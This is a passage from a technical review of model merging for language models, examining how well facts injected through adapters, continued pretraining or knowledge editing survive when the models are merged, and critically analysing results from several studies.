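The scores below, out of 100, measure word overlap with the correct answer on closed-book questions. The questions are about SQuAD passages that the extra network was not trained on. Weight averaging here includes compressing the result back to the original rank.

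| Generator and method | 2 documents | 5 documents | 10 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA, weight averaging | 48.5 | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, latent averaging | 47.6 | 25.2 | 18.6 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, Latent Merger | 50.7 | 29.8 | 21.0 |
| SHINE, weight averaging | 44.6 | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| SHINE, latent averaging | 45.4 | 30.6 | 23.5 |
| SHINE, Latent Merger | 50.2 | 39.8 | 30.2 |

With a passage's own adapter, Doc-to-LoRA scored 66.8 and SHINE scored 56.8. With no adapter, their base models scored 10.6 and 5.0 on a slightly different set of SQuAD passages. Relative to those baselines, weight averaging recovered about two thirds of the Doc-to-LoRA adapters' gain with two documents, a fifth with five and less than a tenth with ten. Latent Merger recovered about 71% with two, 34% with five and 19% with ten.

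Averaging latents without the learned correction did little better than averaging weights, so most of the improvement came from the correction. The advantage shrank on MS MARCO, a set of search-engine questions that the extra network had not trained on. Using Doc-to-LoRA with ten documents, Latent Merger scored 22.2 there and weight averaging scored 20.1. Latent Merger also beat weight averaging with Doc-to-LoRA on two other base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-4B, but with ten documents it still scored less than half as much as the single-document adapters.

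Latent Merger seems to hold up much better with SHINE adapters as the number of documents grows, scoring 24.2 with 20 documents and 21.5 with 50. With Doc-to-LoRA adapters it fell to 13.0, close to the base model's 10.6. But the SHINE score could be this steady because the adapters share a habit, not because the merged model remembers the documents. SHINE's adapters are nearly parallel, and if they all teach the model to answer briefly, that will raise a word-overlap score regardless of what the model remembers. Testing the model with an adapter for an unrelated passage would show how much of the 21.5 comes from habit.

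### When a merge beats a single adapter

All the comparisons so far are between a merge and the right adapter, but a real system may choose the wrong one. On PaperQA, using only the adapter that the text search ranked first did worse than using one joint adapter for all 15 papers. Merging the top three with TIES did almost as well as the joint adapter.

This seems compatible with the steady decline that *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* found when it merged from one to five correct adapters, because the needed adapter was always present in that test and each additional one could only do harm. When the search is unreliable, merging three adapters reduces the high risk of missing the right fact entirely, but it also weakens that fact. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the search is wrong and how much of the fact survives when its adapter is merged at a third of its strength.

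The same study split long documents into chunks and trained a rank-4 adapter on each. It used text search to choose the adapters and TIES to merge them. The last column shows scores for a rank-16 adapter trained on the whole document. All scores are closed-book.

| Test and base model | No adapter | One chunk's adapter | Three merged | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.1 | 20.0 | 22.4 | 27.1 |
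| NarrativeQA, Qwen3-8B | 16.4 | 19.1 | 21.2 | 25.8 |
| QuALITY, Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 37.8 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| QuALITY, Qwen3-8B | 26.1 | 39.5 | 46.3 | 44.1 |

Merging three adapters gave better results than using one in every row of the table, but on NarrativeQA the merged adapter did worse than the adapter for the whole document. The researchers suggest this is because the answers often depend on several distant parts of a story. Chunks of one story are a favourable case for merging because they share characters, places and some events. Several updates may therefore contain the same information, which averaging preserves.

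The QuALITY rows appear to conflict with the Amazon results, in which merged adapters lost nearly everything on the same stories. The low baseline in the first column may explain the difference. Without an adapter, Qwen3-8B scored only 26.1 here, close to the 25 expected from guessing among four options. In Rakotonirina and colleagues' tests, which used a different prompt, the same model scored 43.6 without an adapter or document. The merged score here, 46.3, is barely higher than that. Much of the apparent 20-point gain may therefore come from learning to handle multiple-choice questions rather than remembering the stories.

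Results were mixed for documents of more than 100,000 tokens. On LongBench v2, merged chunk adapters scored 36.7 with a small Qwen model, while an adapter trained on the whole document scored 23.3. With Qwen3-8B, both methods scored 30.0. The test used only 30 documents, which is too few to conclude much.

Merged adapters were most useful when the document was also in the prompt. On NarrativeQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.8 with the full text alone, 33.6 with one chunk's adapter added and 38.8 with a merge of three added. Qwen3-8B scored 35.2, 24.5 and 37.2 in the same conditions. This resembles the open-book results in *Mostly Reading*, where merging preserved reading behaviour much better than facts. A single chunk's adapter may distract the model with details of one passage, and averaging several adapters would weaken those details while preserving the reading behaviour they share.

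### Why the results disagree

The number of documents merged explains much of the variation in results. Merging two documents kept roughly two thirds or more of the gain with generated adapters, and 29% to 49% of joint training's gain with whole memory models. With five documents, weight averaging recovered about 20% of the gain for Doc-to-LoRA adapters and 2% to 7% in the Amazon tests.

It does not explain why the Amazon tests and the smallest merges in *Mostly Reading* gave different results. Pulici and colleagues found that merged adapters for two or four Wikipedia articles recalled about as many facts as the specialists, though the results were noisy. Rakotonirina and colleagues lost over 90% of the gain when they merged adapters for three documents. Prior exposure plausibly explains the difference, because a diluted update may be enough for a fact the base model had already partly learned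 but not for a figure from an unfamiliar earnings report.

Merging three adapters worked fairly well on PaperQA, even though its researchers had checked that the base model did not already know the papers, so prior exposure does not fully explain the results. The type of test probably also matters. Two thirds of the PaperQA questions are about relationships between ideas or the logic of an argument, and partly correct answers earn partial marks. A model that only vaguely remembers a paper can do reasonably well on such questions, but it would need a more exact memory of a company's accounts to state its revenue.

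## Which injected facts survive a merge

The document merges suggested that a fact is more likely to survive if the base model had already partly learned it. Rahamim and colleagues tested this with one fact per adapter. Their results support a rival explanation for the losses, that merging damages whatever is new to the base model, whether fact or skill.

### Facts the base model nearly knew

Each of the 639 single-fact adapters corrected one of Llama-3.2-3B's wrong answers to PopQA, a set of questions about named entities. Each adapter changed one weight matrix in one layer, at rank 64. The adapters were trained on passages rather than on the test questions, so their training did not include the test format.

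The mergeability score of an update u is its average success over random sets of partners:

S(u) = average over partner sets P of f(base + merge of u and P)

Here f is 1 if the merged model answers the question for u correctly and 0 otherwise. To estimate the score, Rahamim and colleagues drew 50 other adapters at random, merged all 51 with KnOTS and asked the merged model the question. They made five or ten such draws per fact.

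Some facts consistently survived merging, while others were consistently lost. Chance alone would not produce this pattern. If every fact had a 50% chance of surviving each merge, only about one in a thousand would survive all ten merges.

The best predictor of a fact's mergeability score was how close the base model had come to the right answer. Rahamim and colleagues measured this gap as the base model's probability for its preferred answer minus its probability for the correct one. The smaller the gap, the higher the score tended to be. Training had also raised the probability of the correct answer more for high-scoring facts. Both results fit the logit example, in which a fact survives if the gain from training is large compared with the base model's deficit. The link between gap and score also appeared in a Qwen model, with adapters of rank 8 and 256, and with full fine-tuning.

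For facts with a perfect score, the base model had ranked the correct answers lower than the trend would suggest. This need not contradict the main finding, because a very uncertain model spreads its probability over many options, and an answer ranked fifth can be only slightly less probable than the one ranked first.

### What the eight-option test leaves open

A near miss is easy to correct, and many changes to the model might correct it by accident. Every merge in the experiment included the fact's own adapter, so the experiment didn't measure how often 50 unrelated adapters would have corrected the answer without it. The random-adapter control in *Mostly Reading* showed how much such a comparison can change the interpretation.

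The results for plain averaging make the missing control more important. Averaging 51 adapters leaves about 2% of each update, yet more facts scored perfectly under plain averaging than under TIES or KnOTS, and hardly any had a middling score. The training may have been strong enough for 2% of an update to suffice. Or the part that all the adapters share may have corrected the same answers in every draw. A shared correction should have favoured near misses, but the link with the base model's gap disappeared under plain averaging. Rahamim and colleagues suggest that there were too few middling scores to show a trend.

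The test was also fairly easy. The seven wrong options were answers to other PopQA questions, so some may have been the wrong kind of answer, which the model could have eliminated without knowing the fact. The base model chose correctly 57% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. A model that picks the right answer from eight options may still give a different one when it has to produce the answer itself, so survival in this test is not evidence of free recall.

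### The matching result for skills

Rahamim and colleagues repeated the experiment with their 81 skill adapters, from a public collection for Mistral-7B-Instruct. They merged each adapter with ten others, in five random draws, and scored it by the merged model's accuracy on its task. Adapters scored higher when the base model already did well on their task. This fits the earlier suggestion that skills may survive better than facts only because the base model had already partly learned them.

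The evidence from skills is weaker than it looks, though, because this score, like retention, includes what the base model could already do. Base accuracy would therefore be linked to the merged score even if merging removed the same share of every specialist's gain. The facts don't have this problem because the base model got every one wrong.

The two experiments also do not show whether facts or skills survive merging better, because they used different base models and different measures of success, and the facts had five times as many merge partners.

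Rahamim and colleagues also used their finding to set merge weights, giving each update a weight proportional to exp((1 − base accuracy)/τ), where a smaller τ makes the weights more unequal. With τ at 0.5, a task with a base accuracy of 0.10 would get about five times the weight of one at 0.90. In a merge of two weak and two strong tasks, the weak tasks kept more of their fine-tuned performance and the strong ones lost little or nothing. This is what we would expect from dilution, but the evidence comes from only one set of four tasks.

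### Update size, partners and merging method

Update size was a poor predictor for facts. Its correlation with the mergeability score was 0.10, and the correlation for the update's strongest single direction was 0.09. Among the skill adapters, the lowest-scoring group had an average update length of 1.15, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 for the other groups. Larger updates may have caused more damage, or the tasks hardest for the base model may have required larger updates.

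The other facts in a merge also seemed to matter little to whether a fact survived. Rahamim and colleagues merged facts that had perfect scores with groups of facts that had low, middling or high scores. The facts with perfect scores survived about equally well in every group, so they concluded that mergeability is mainly a property of the update itself.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, dispute this. They merged all 190 pairs of 20 image classifiers with five methods and tried to predict average retention from 28 measures comparing the two models in each pair. For pairs that included a task left out of the fitting, predicted and actual retention had a correlation of 0.45 to 0.70. The most useful measures compared the two models' gradients, the directions in which further training would move their weights. Pairs with similar gradients merged better under every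 method, while the importance of other measures varied with the method.

The two results are compatible. Differences between individual partners tend to average out across 50 random partners in a merge of 51, whereas in a merge of two, the one partner supplies half of the result. Rahamim and colleagues also varied only their partners' scores, not how similar their content was. Zhou and colleagues did not include the base model's accuracy among their 28 measures, so they did not test whether familiarity would have predicted more.

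The scores depended on the number of partners. Fewer facts failed every time with ten partners than with 50. Scores from large merges did not predict which facts would do best in merges of about five adapters, so they are of limited use for a document system that merges three to five adapters per question.

### Long training and hard examples

Another predictor, from Horoi and colleagues, is how late in training a model learns something. They fine-tuned image classifiers for up to 2,048 steps and rated each training example's difficulty by the model's error on it after 32 steps. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the examples accounted for more than half of the remaining error.

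To measure memorisation, the researchers trained 40 models per dataset, leaving some examples out of each model's training data. An example's memorisation score is how much higher confidence in its correct label is among models trained on it than among models that weren't. For hard examples, the score rose from 0.21 at step 256 to 0.45 at step 2,048. It stayed near 0.05 for examples of medium difficulty and at or below 0.01 for easy ones. The examples lost in merging were mostly hard, so much of what the models learned late did not survive.

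Early stopping avoids some of this late memorisation. Horoi and colleagues tested it on seven language tasks with T5, an older language model. They ended each specialist's training when its accuracy on held-out data stopped improving. The stricter version checked more often and gave up sooner. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Training | Average steps | Specialists | Plain average | Task arithmetic | TIES |
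|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 2,048 | 82.0 | 65.0 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| Early stopping | 485 | 82.3 | 63.4 | 75.0 | 76.9 |
| Stricter early stopping | 269 | 81.3 | 62.8 | 74.0 | 77.0 |

Stopping training early improved task arithmetic and TIES by four to five points but made plain averaging slightly worse. This is probably because averaging seven models keeps only a seventh of each update, and longer training partly makes up for that dilution by producing larger updates. The other two methods can use a larger merge weight, so they gain less from large updates and suffer more from interference.

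Horoi and colleagues attribute the damage to interference between the memorised details of different tasks. Their measurements on image models support this only modestly. Between steps 4 and 2,048, the share of important weights that two models changed in opposite directions rose from 7.2% to 8.0%. The overlap between the weights each model changed most rose from 26% to 30%.

Removing the hardest 1% to 10% of examples from training made the merged models less accurate. A model also has to memorise new facts, so stopping training before it does would leave no new facts to merge.

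Late learning is also hard to separate from unfamiliarity. If a model still gets an example badly wrong after 32 steps, pretraining probably prepared it poorly for that example. Merging may therefore lose the hard examples because the base model favoured the wrong answers, rather than because the specialist learned them late. Horoi and colleagues analysed difficulty only in image classifiers, so their analysis provides no direct evidence about injected facts.

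### Shared and unshared knowledge

Zaman and colleagues claim that merging keeps what models share and loses what they don't. They proposed that a merged model's score on any test should lie between the lowest and highest scores of the models that went into it. Under this rule, the merged model has to match the originals if they all do equally well, but its score can fall anywhere in a wide range if only one of them does well. The rule is a working hypothesis with exceptions, since the merged models sometimes beat every specialist at judging film reviews.

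In the memorisation test, the merged model forgot more of the articles that only one model had seen as more models were averaged. The memorisation ratio, which is lower the more a model has memorised, was 0.48 for these articles after averaging two models, 0.66 after three and 0.76 after four. It stayed between 0.23 and 0.24 for articles that all the models had seen.

Repeating the test with BERT shows how closely this follows dilution. A BERT model trained on a given article scored about 0.15 on it, while models trained only on other news articles scored about 0.25. The 0.10 difference is the gain from training on that article. For unshared articles, averaging two models kept about 55% of this gain, averaging three kept 36% and averaging four kept 13%. Dilution alone would give 50%, 33% and 25%. For shared articles, the averages kept roughly 92%, 88% and 75%.

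Zaman and colleagues also varied the length of training, which helps to separate late memorisation from overlap. These are the GPT-2 ratios for three models:

| Passes through the training data | Each model on its own articles | Average, articles one model saw | Average, articles all three saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 15 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.13 |

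Going from 5 to 20 passes made each model memorise its articles much more strongly. The merge kept nearly all of this extra memorisation for the shared articles, so what a model learns late in training can survive a merge. For the unshared articles, the ratio hardly changed. This comparison is less clear because the longer training also made the models much worse at predicting articles they had not seen, which could hide some extra memorisation in the merged model.

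Two models that give the same answers can still merge badly if they reach those answers differently. In one test, Zaman and colleagues taught one BERT model to follow a marker word wherever it appeared and another to follow it only if a second marker was present. Both models were almost perfect on reviews containing both markers, where either rule gives the right label, but accuracy dropped for merges partway between them. By the same reasoning, two adapters that both teach a fact might fail to reinforce each other if they store it differently.

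To explain the pattern, Zaman and colleagues estimated which weights each model relied on. They used Fisher information, which measures how much a small change to a weight would alter the model's predictions. They then scored the overlap between pairs of models, where 0 means the two models rely on entirely different weights. The overlap was 0.81 and 0.77 for the shared task of judging reviews, and 0.69 and 0.68 for the unshared shortcuts. They conclude that shared knowledge occupies similar weights and unshared knowledge occupies distinct ones. The lower overlap for the shortcuts is consistent with this, but 0.69 is still large, and they tested only two pairs.

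### Models trained one after another

*Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* tested the same claim with small image classifiers. Continual learning means teaching a model new tasks in sequence without losing the old ones. One task added a coloured patch whose hue revealed the right label to the corner of each image. Another added a patch of black and white noise that also revealed the label. The base model, which had trained on images without patches, was 61.3% accurate.

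When the two models were trained separately from the base model, each was at least 98.5% accurate with its own patch. Their average was only 65.0% accurate with the coloured patch, compared with 59.4% for the model that had learned only the noise patch. When both models had trained on the coloured patch, their average was 96.7% accurate.

Unshared knowledge lasted better when the second model continued from the first instead of starting from the base model. The average of the two then scored 79.7% with the coloured patch. The arithmetic suggests why. If the first stage of training adds update u₁ and the second adds u₂, the models are base + u₁ and base + u₁ + u₂. Their average is:

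base + u₁ + (u₂ ÷ 2)

The first update keeps its full size because both models contain it, so the drop from over 98% to 79.7% must come from interference by the second update. The merge dilutes the second update. Even with 70% of the merge weight on the second model, accuracy with the noise patch was 73.6%, against 99.3% for that model alone.

Training in sequence thus turns some unshared content into shared content, but the adapters can no longer be trained independently. The study used only two models at a time and tested visual patterns, so the size of the benefit for facts is unknown.

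### Where the three predictors disagree

Prior familiarity, late memorisation and overlap often predict the same result, because a new fact from one document is unfamiliar, hard to learn and unshared. They can be told apart only by cases in which these properties separate. The table gives what each would predict if it were the only thing that mattered:

| Case | Prior familiarity | Late memorisation | Overlap | Observed |
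|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text, memorised late by every model | Lost | Lost | Kept | Mostly kept (news articles) |
| Nearly known fact, in one model | Kept | Kept | Lost | Often kept (PopQA) |
| New but easily learned rule, in one model | Lost | Kept | Lost | Mostly lost (shortcuts, patches) |

No single predictor is correct in all three cases. Overlap fails on the PopQA facts, because some survived every merge even though each was the target of only one adapter. Familiarity fails on the shared news articles, and late memorisation fails in two of the three cases.

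Familiarity and overlap work well together, because they affect different parts of the logit calculation. If k of the N merged updates teach a fact in the same way, its lead after averaging is:

(k × a ÷ N) − g

With ten models, a training gain of a = 6 and a base-model deficit of g = 2, a fact in one update fails by 1.4 logits, while a fact in four updates survives by 0.4. If the base model's deficit is only 0.5, a fact in one update survives by 0.1.

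Late memorisation could still have an effect through the length of training. According to the formula, training longer on a fact should help it survive because it increases a. Consistent with this, PopQA facts with larger training gains scored higher. But the overtraining results suggest that longer training can also hurt, since larger and more idiosyncratic updates cause more interference. The effect may depend on the merge weight, as it did for T5, where long training slightly helped plain averaging but hurt the methods with tuned weights. None of these studies varied training length for facts injected into only one of the merged adapters and then tested whether the merged model could recall them.

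## Merging models trained further on a domain, a language or corrected facts

To teach a model a whole field or a new language, developers usually use continued pretraining rather than training one adapter per document. Continued pretraining resumes next-word training on a large body of text from that field or language. Merging the result with a chat model or another specialist could save a second round of training. Although the training text contains many facts, these merges are weak evidence on whether those facts survive, because the usual tests rarely include questions about specific facts. The updates can also be large enough to break merging methods that work for skills.

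### Why continued pretraining makes larger updates

Instruction tuning uses a limited set of examples, and the base model can often come close to the right answers already. Continued pretraining may use billions of words on changing topics, which the model never predicts perfectly, so the training keeps changing the weights.

DARE drops random entries of an update and enlarges the rest. Yu and colleagues, who introduced it, found that fine-tuning usually changed each weight by less than 0.002, while continued pretraining could quickly produce changes of around 0.03. They concluded that DARE works for changes as small as those from fine-tuning but may fail for larger ones.

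Yu and colleagues tested WizardCoder, a programming model fine-tuned from Code Llama. Code Llama is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens of code-related data. Most entries in WizardCoder's update are below 0.0002 when measured from Code Llama, but many exceed 0.01 when measured from Llama 2, because the update then includes all the code training. When they dropped 10% of this larger update, the score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 63.4 to zero.

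The arithmetic of random dropping helps to explain the collapse. Dropping and rescaling adds noise to each entry. If p is the share of entries dropped, the typical size of the noise is:

noise = size of entry × √(p ÷ (1 − p))

Dropping 10% of the entries in a large update can disturb a model more than dropping 90% of those in a small one. The noise is 0.010 for an entry of 0.03 with 10% dropped, compared with 0.006 for an entry of 0.002 with 90% dropped.

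Ueda, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*, compared how far whole models lay from their base models. Adjusted for model size, the distance for a mathematics model made by continued pretraining was 1.9 times that of one model fine-tuned for mathematics and 4.7 times that of another. The comparison is rough because the fine-tuned models had a different, older base.

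A larger fine-tuning update does not necessarily contain more facts. Yu and colleagues argue that knowledge comes from pretraining and that fine-tuning only unlocks it. As evidence, they report that one fine-tuned mathematics model's score fell from 64.2 to 0.4 when they removed 10% of its complete weights, rather than 10% of its update. Removing complete weights damages the base weights and the update together, so the result shows that the model needs its base weights, but it can't be used to tell which facts or skills fine-tuning added.

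### A chat model merged with a South-East Asian language model

The same team then tried to merge a model with a large update. In *Extend Model Merging from Fine-Tuned to Pre-Trained Large Language Models*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) combined two descendants of Qwen1.5, aiming for a single model with the abilities of both. Qwen1.5-Chat had been tuned to follow instructions, and Sailor had been made by continued pretraining on South-East Asian languages.

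Randomly dropping part of Sailor's update hurt the model badly even before any merging. With 10% of the update dropped, the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 72.2 to 64.2 on a Vietnamese test of everyday reasoning with two options per question. With 30% dropped, it scored 55.6, not far above guessing. Dropping the smallest 10% of entries did no harm, and dropping the smallest half lowered the score by only about two points. Dropping the smallest 80%, the usual amount in TIES, reduced it to 59.0. Sailor's small changes were therefore partly redundant, but much less so than those of a typical fine-tuned model.

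Yu and colleagues proposed a method, WIDEN, to give each model a suitable influence despite the difference in update size. It treats each column of a weight matrix as a vector and measures how far the column's length and direction have moved from the base model. It then ranks each model's columns from least to most changed. Because the ranks run from near 0 to 1 within each model, Sailor's larger changes do not automatically dominate.

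WIDEN next turns the ranks into merge weights. With two models, the initial formula gives every column a weight between about 0.27 and 0.73, and the two models' weights add up to 1. Score calibration then raises the weight to 1 for columns whose rank passes a threshold. If both models pass it for the same column, the merge adds both changes at full size. Calibration seems to have mattered most. In the 7-billion-parameter merge, it raised scores on South-East Asian languages by 73% on average, compared with 20% for treating length and direction separately. Much of WIDEN's benefit may therefore come from avoiding dilution.

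The table gives results for the 14-billion-parameter models. The first two columns show average scores on the South-East Asian tests, first for those that require an answer from a supplied passage and then for those that are multiple-choice. These averages are calculated from the separate test scores. The last column is the average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Yu and colleagues use to represent instruction following. SLERP averages two sets of weights by moving along an arc between them instead of a straight line.

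| Model | Answers from a passage | Multiple choice | All South-East Asian tests | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 (base) | 67.8 | 51.7 | 59.1 | 66.7 |
| Qwen1.5-Chat | 52.0 | 55.2 | 53.7 | 68.1 |
| Sailor | 65.2 | 55.3 | 59.9 | 64.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 19.9 | 58.6 | 40.7 | 66.3 |
| SLERP | 42.6 | 55.5 | 49.5 | 67.6 |
| TIES | 5.1 | 46.8 | 27.6 | 49.6 |
| WIDEN | 63.6 | 56.3 | 59.7 | 66.8 |

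Yu and colleagues conclude that the standard methods lose Sailor's multilingual ability. But the model merged with task arithmetic beat Sailor by three points on the multiple-choice tests and fell 45 points behind it on the passage tests, which were in the same group of languages. A model that had lost the languages should have done badly on both, so the split suggests a narrower loss for task arithmetic.

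Conflicting answer formats could produce this pattern. The passage tests score answers by exact match and word overlap with a short reference, so a correct but wordy answer scores poorly. Even without merging, Qwen1.5-Chat scored well below its base model on these tests. The tests also don't require recalling facts, since the answer is in the prompt. TIES did badly on everything, which suggests general damage instead.

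WIDEN clearly avoided the damage, but it barely improved on the base model, scoring 59.7 and 66.8 on the two benchmarks against the base's 59.1 and 66.7. Sailor itself beat the base by only 0.8 points on the language tests. At 7 billion parameters, Sailor's advantage was 2.9 points, but WIDEN recovered 22% of it and scored three points below the base on the leaderboard. These averages cannot show whether WIDEN preserved much of what Sailor had learned.

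A set of Javanese school exam questions came closest to testing recall. At 14 billion parameters, the base model scored 26.2, the chat model 29.9 and Sailor 32.9. The models merged with task arithmetic and WIDEN scored 33.7 and 32.6, so both seem to have preserved Sailor's improvement. However, exam questions can also test reasoning and language, and the chat model achieved over half of that improvement without Sailor's training.

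### Specialists in finance, mathematics and Japanese

Ueda and colleagues merged three public specialists made by continuing to pretrain Llama-3-8B, one on finance, one on mathematics and one on Japanese. They scored the models on 18 financial tasks. They first merged each specialist with the base model, then merged the two best results, and finally added the third. At every stage they tried task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE followed by TIES, with nine settings for each method.

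The average scores before merging were 24.9 for the base, 35.9 for the finance specialist, 23.9 for mathematics and 25.3 for Japanese. These are the best scores after merging:

| Models merged | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE with TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base and finance | 36.5 | 35.7 | 34.5 |
| Base and mathematics | 27.4 | 26.5 | 25.2 |
| Base and Japanese | 26.0 | 26.2 | 25.6 |
| Two specialists | 38.9 | 38.4 | 33.8 |
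| All three specialists | 37.8 | 31.6 | 24.9 |

The two specialists in the fourth row are finance and mathematics, except for DARE, where they are finance and Japanese.

Ueda and colleagues looked for three effects: recovery, where merging a specialist with its base restores abilities that continued pretraining had damaged; complementarity, where specialists make up for each other's weaknesses; and emergence, where a merged model can do something that neither of its source models could. Their two main measures, both averaged over the tasks, were the merged model's score minus the mean score of its source models, and its score minus that of the best source model.

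The evidence for recovery is mixed. The model made by merging the finance specialist with the base scored 6.1 points above the mean of the two, but only 0.6 points above the specialist alone. The mathematics result is stronger, because the merged model beat both the specialist and the base by at least 2.5 points. All of the tasks were financial, so neither result shows that merging restored general knowledge.

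Merging the finance and mathematics specialists produced the clearest benefit. With task arithmetic, the merged model scored on average 2.0 points higher than whichever of the two was better at each task. Adding the third specialist lowered the average with every method. DARE did worst, and its merge of all three scored no higher than the original base model. DARE worked best when it dropped only 10% or 20% of each update. Dropping a larger share often lowered scores, as the noise calculation predicts for large updates.

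The scores may be somewhat high because Ueda and colleagues chose the merge settings on the same 18 tasks that they report. Still, the finance specialist's 11-point advantage plainly survived merging with the base and with the mathematics specialist. Whether any of that advantage consists of facts depends on what the tasks require:

| Main requirement | Tasks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Judging or labelling a supplied English text | Sentiment in two datasets, headlines, names of companies and other entities | 4 |
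| Labelling text in English, Japanese or 15 languages | MultiFin | 3 |
| Calculating from supplied tables or documents | ConvFinQA, DocMathEval | 7 |
| Calculating with financial concepts | FinanceMath | 4 |
| Recalling a fact with no document | None | 0 |

FinanceMath comes closest to testing knowledge, because a model may need to know a financial definition or formula to answer a question. But a wrong answer could come from a forgotten formula or from bad arithmetic, and adding a mathematics specialist could correct the arithmetic without restoring the formula. The merged models improved on FinanceMath and on DocMathEval, where the figures come from a supplied document, and better calculation could explain both improvements.

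Part of the finance specialist's score may also come from practice at such tasks, because its developers used a form of continued pretraining that adds instructions and responses to the raw text. It may have learned facts about companies and markets, but also how to label headlines and answer questions about tables.

One example that Ueda and colleagues present as emergence illustrates how little recall was needed. The question gave a table of investment results and asked for the change from a 2017 value of −$46 million to a hypothetical 2018 value of $20 million. The finance model picked the wrong number from the table, and the mathematics model discussed irrelevant figures. The merged model reached the correct answer, $66 million, but its working was muddled because it first described −$46 million as the change between 2016 and 2017 and then used it as the 2017 value.

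On the next question, however, the mathematics model correctly calculated a 79.5% rise in revenue, while the merged model rescaled the earlier year's revenue for no reason and answered 0.81%. Both prompts supplied the necessary figures, so the examples concern reading and calculation.

### One knowledge update added to one instruction update

A Japanese finance model from 2024 offers a more direct test, because its benchmark includes professional exams. Hirano and Imajo (2024), in *The Construction of Instruction-tuned LLMs for Finance without Instruction Data*, wanted a financial assistant but had no financial instructions to train on. They continued the pretraining of a 14-billion-parameter Japanese model on central bank speeches, company reports and other financial documents. They then added the update that had turned the same base into a general chat model:

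merged weights = base weights + finance update + instruction update

Both merge weights are 1, so the merge adds both updates at full strength. If the finance facts disappear, the instruction update must have interfered with them or changed how the model answers.

The finance training was also light for continued pretraining. It made five passes over 370 million tokens, less than a thousandth of Code Llama's 500 billion, at a very low learning rate. Some of the documents were rewritten as question-and-answer pairs or multiple-choice questions, so the model was also trained on the test format.

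The table shows accuracy in per cent on four exams:

| Exam | Base | Finance training | Instruction tuning | Both updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities analysis | 47.4 | 52.6 | 50.0 | 57.9 |
| Accountancy (auditing) | 16.1 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 21.4 |
| Financial planning | 33.9 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Securities sales | 45.6 | 56.1 | 50.9 | 47.4 |
| Mean | 35.7 | 40.4 | 39.0 | 40.6 |

On average, the merged model did as well as the finance model, but the results on separate exams show no consistent pattern. In securities analysis, the merged model beat both of the models it was made from. In securities sales, where finance training had helped most, it lost over four fifths of the improvement. Either result could be due to chance. The reported margins of error imply that the analysis exam had only 38 questions and the sales exam 57, so the apparent loss in securities sales amounts to five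 questions.

Instruction tuning without any financial documents raised the mean score by 3.3 points. As with the medical benchmarks, part of an exam score may reflect skill at answering the questions rather than knowledge. The merged model scored only 1.6 points higher than the instruction-tuned one, which is weak evidence that the finance training added facts that survived merging.

Hirano and Imajo report a much larger improvement in the quality of written answers. GPT-4o rated the merged model at 2.58 out of 10 on financial prompts, compared with 1.11 for the base model, 0.19 for the finance model and 0.03 for the general chat model. The chat model's near-zero score probably means that it failed to respond properly to the prompts, and in one example it produced no output at all. The ratings therefore mostly show that the merged model could produce usable answers, though still poor ones.

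Another example is more relevant to recall because the model had to produce names rather than choose an option. When Hirano and Imajo asked for companies related to semiconductors, the merged model listed ten, including seven Japanese firms such as Renesas and Tokyo Electron. The general chat model listed five, of which only Sony was Japanese. The finance documents are a plausible source of the merged model's names, but Hirano and Imajo do not show the base model's answer, so the names may have come from its original pretraining.

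They attribute the merge's success to the independence of its two updates, whose mean cosine across layers was 0.002. But nearly perpendicular updates can still affect the same behaviour, as happened in the merged reasoning models. The low cosine is consistent with the merge preserving both facts and instruction following, but the exam results are too uncertain to establish that it did.

### Corrected facts merged with the original model

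Researchers can test facts directly in knowledge editing because they have a list of the associations they tried to change. In *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on question-answer pairs. They then merged it with the original model to keep the edits while undoing the damage that fine-tuning had done elsewhere.

The procedure trains only part of the fifth layer. It works on one fact at a time, stops when the model's error on that fact is low enough, and returns to the fact in later passes in case the model has forgotten it. The merge then multiplies the update by a number below one and keeps only its largest entries. The test uses only one set of facts, so it examines the effects of dilution and trimming, not interference between specialist models.

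Fu and colleagues used four collections of facts. Edit success is the share of edited questions that the model answers as intended. Locality measures whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

| Facts | Edit success before merging | After | Locality before merging | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE, general questions | 99.8 | 97.0 | 36.7 | 26.4 |
| Recent facts from Wikidata | 100.0 | 96.6 | 31.9 | 41.6 |
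| Biographies from Wikipedia | 99.5 | 96.5 | 64.3 | 75.2 |
| False facts based on Wikidata | 99.1 | 84.0 | 26.4 | 42.0 |

Most edits survived very well, and in three of the four collections merging made the model less likely to change unrelated answers. This is good evidence that injected facts can survive at least some merging. However, Fu and colleagues report a best scaling ratio of about 0.8. If that is the merge weight, merging shrank the update containing the facts by only a fifth, much less than averaging even two models would.

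False facts suffered about five times the loss of the others. The logit calculation suggests a reason. Training stops at a similar level of error for every fact, so each edited answer should finish with a similar lead, L, over its rivals. If the base model's deficit was g, the gain from training must have been L + g. With a merge weight of w, the new lead is:

w × (L + g) − g = (w × L) − ((1 − w) × g)

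Suppose L is 2 and w is 0.8, so two answers each lead by 2 logits before the merge. After the merge, the one that the base model had placed 2 logits behind still leads by 1.2, while the one it had placed 9 behind loses by 0.2. A false fact has to displace a true one that the base model may know well, so its deficit is likely to be large.

The merged model's ZsRE scores may be wrong. All five, including edit success and locality, are identical to those the paper lists in another table for one setting of the fine-tuning procedure. Either that table also describes merged models, or one of the two contains the wrong figures. The other three collections do not have this problem.

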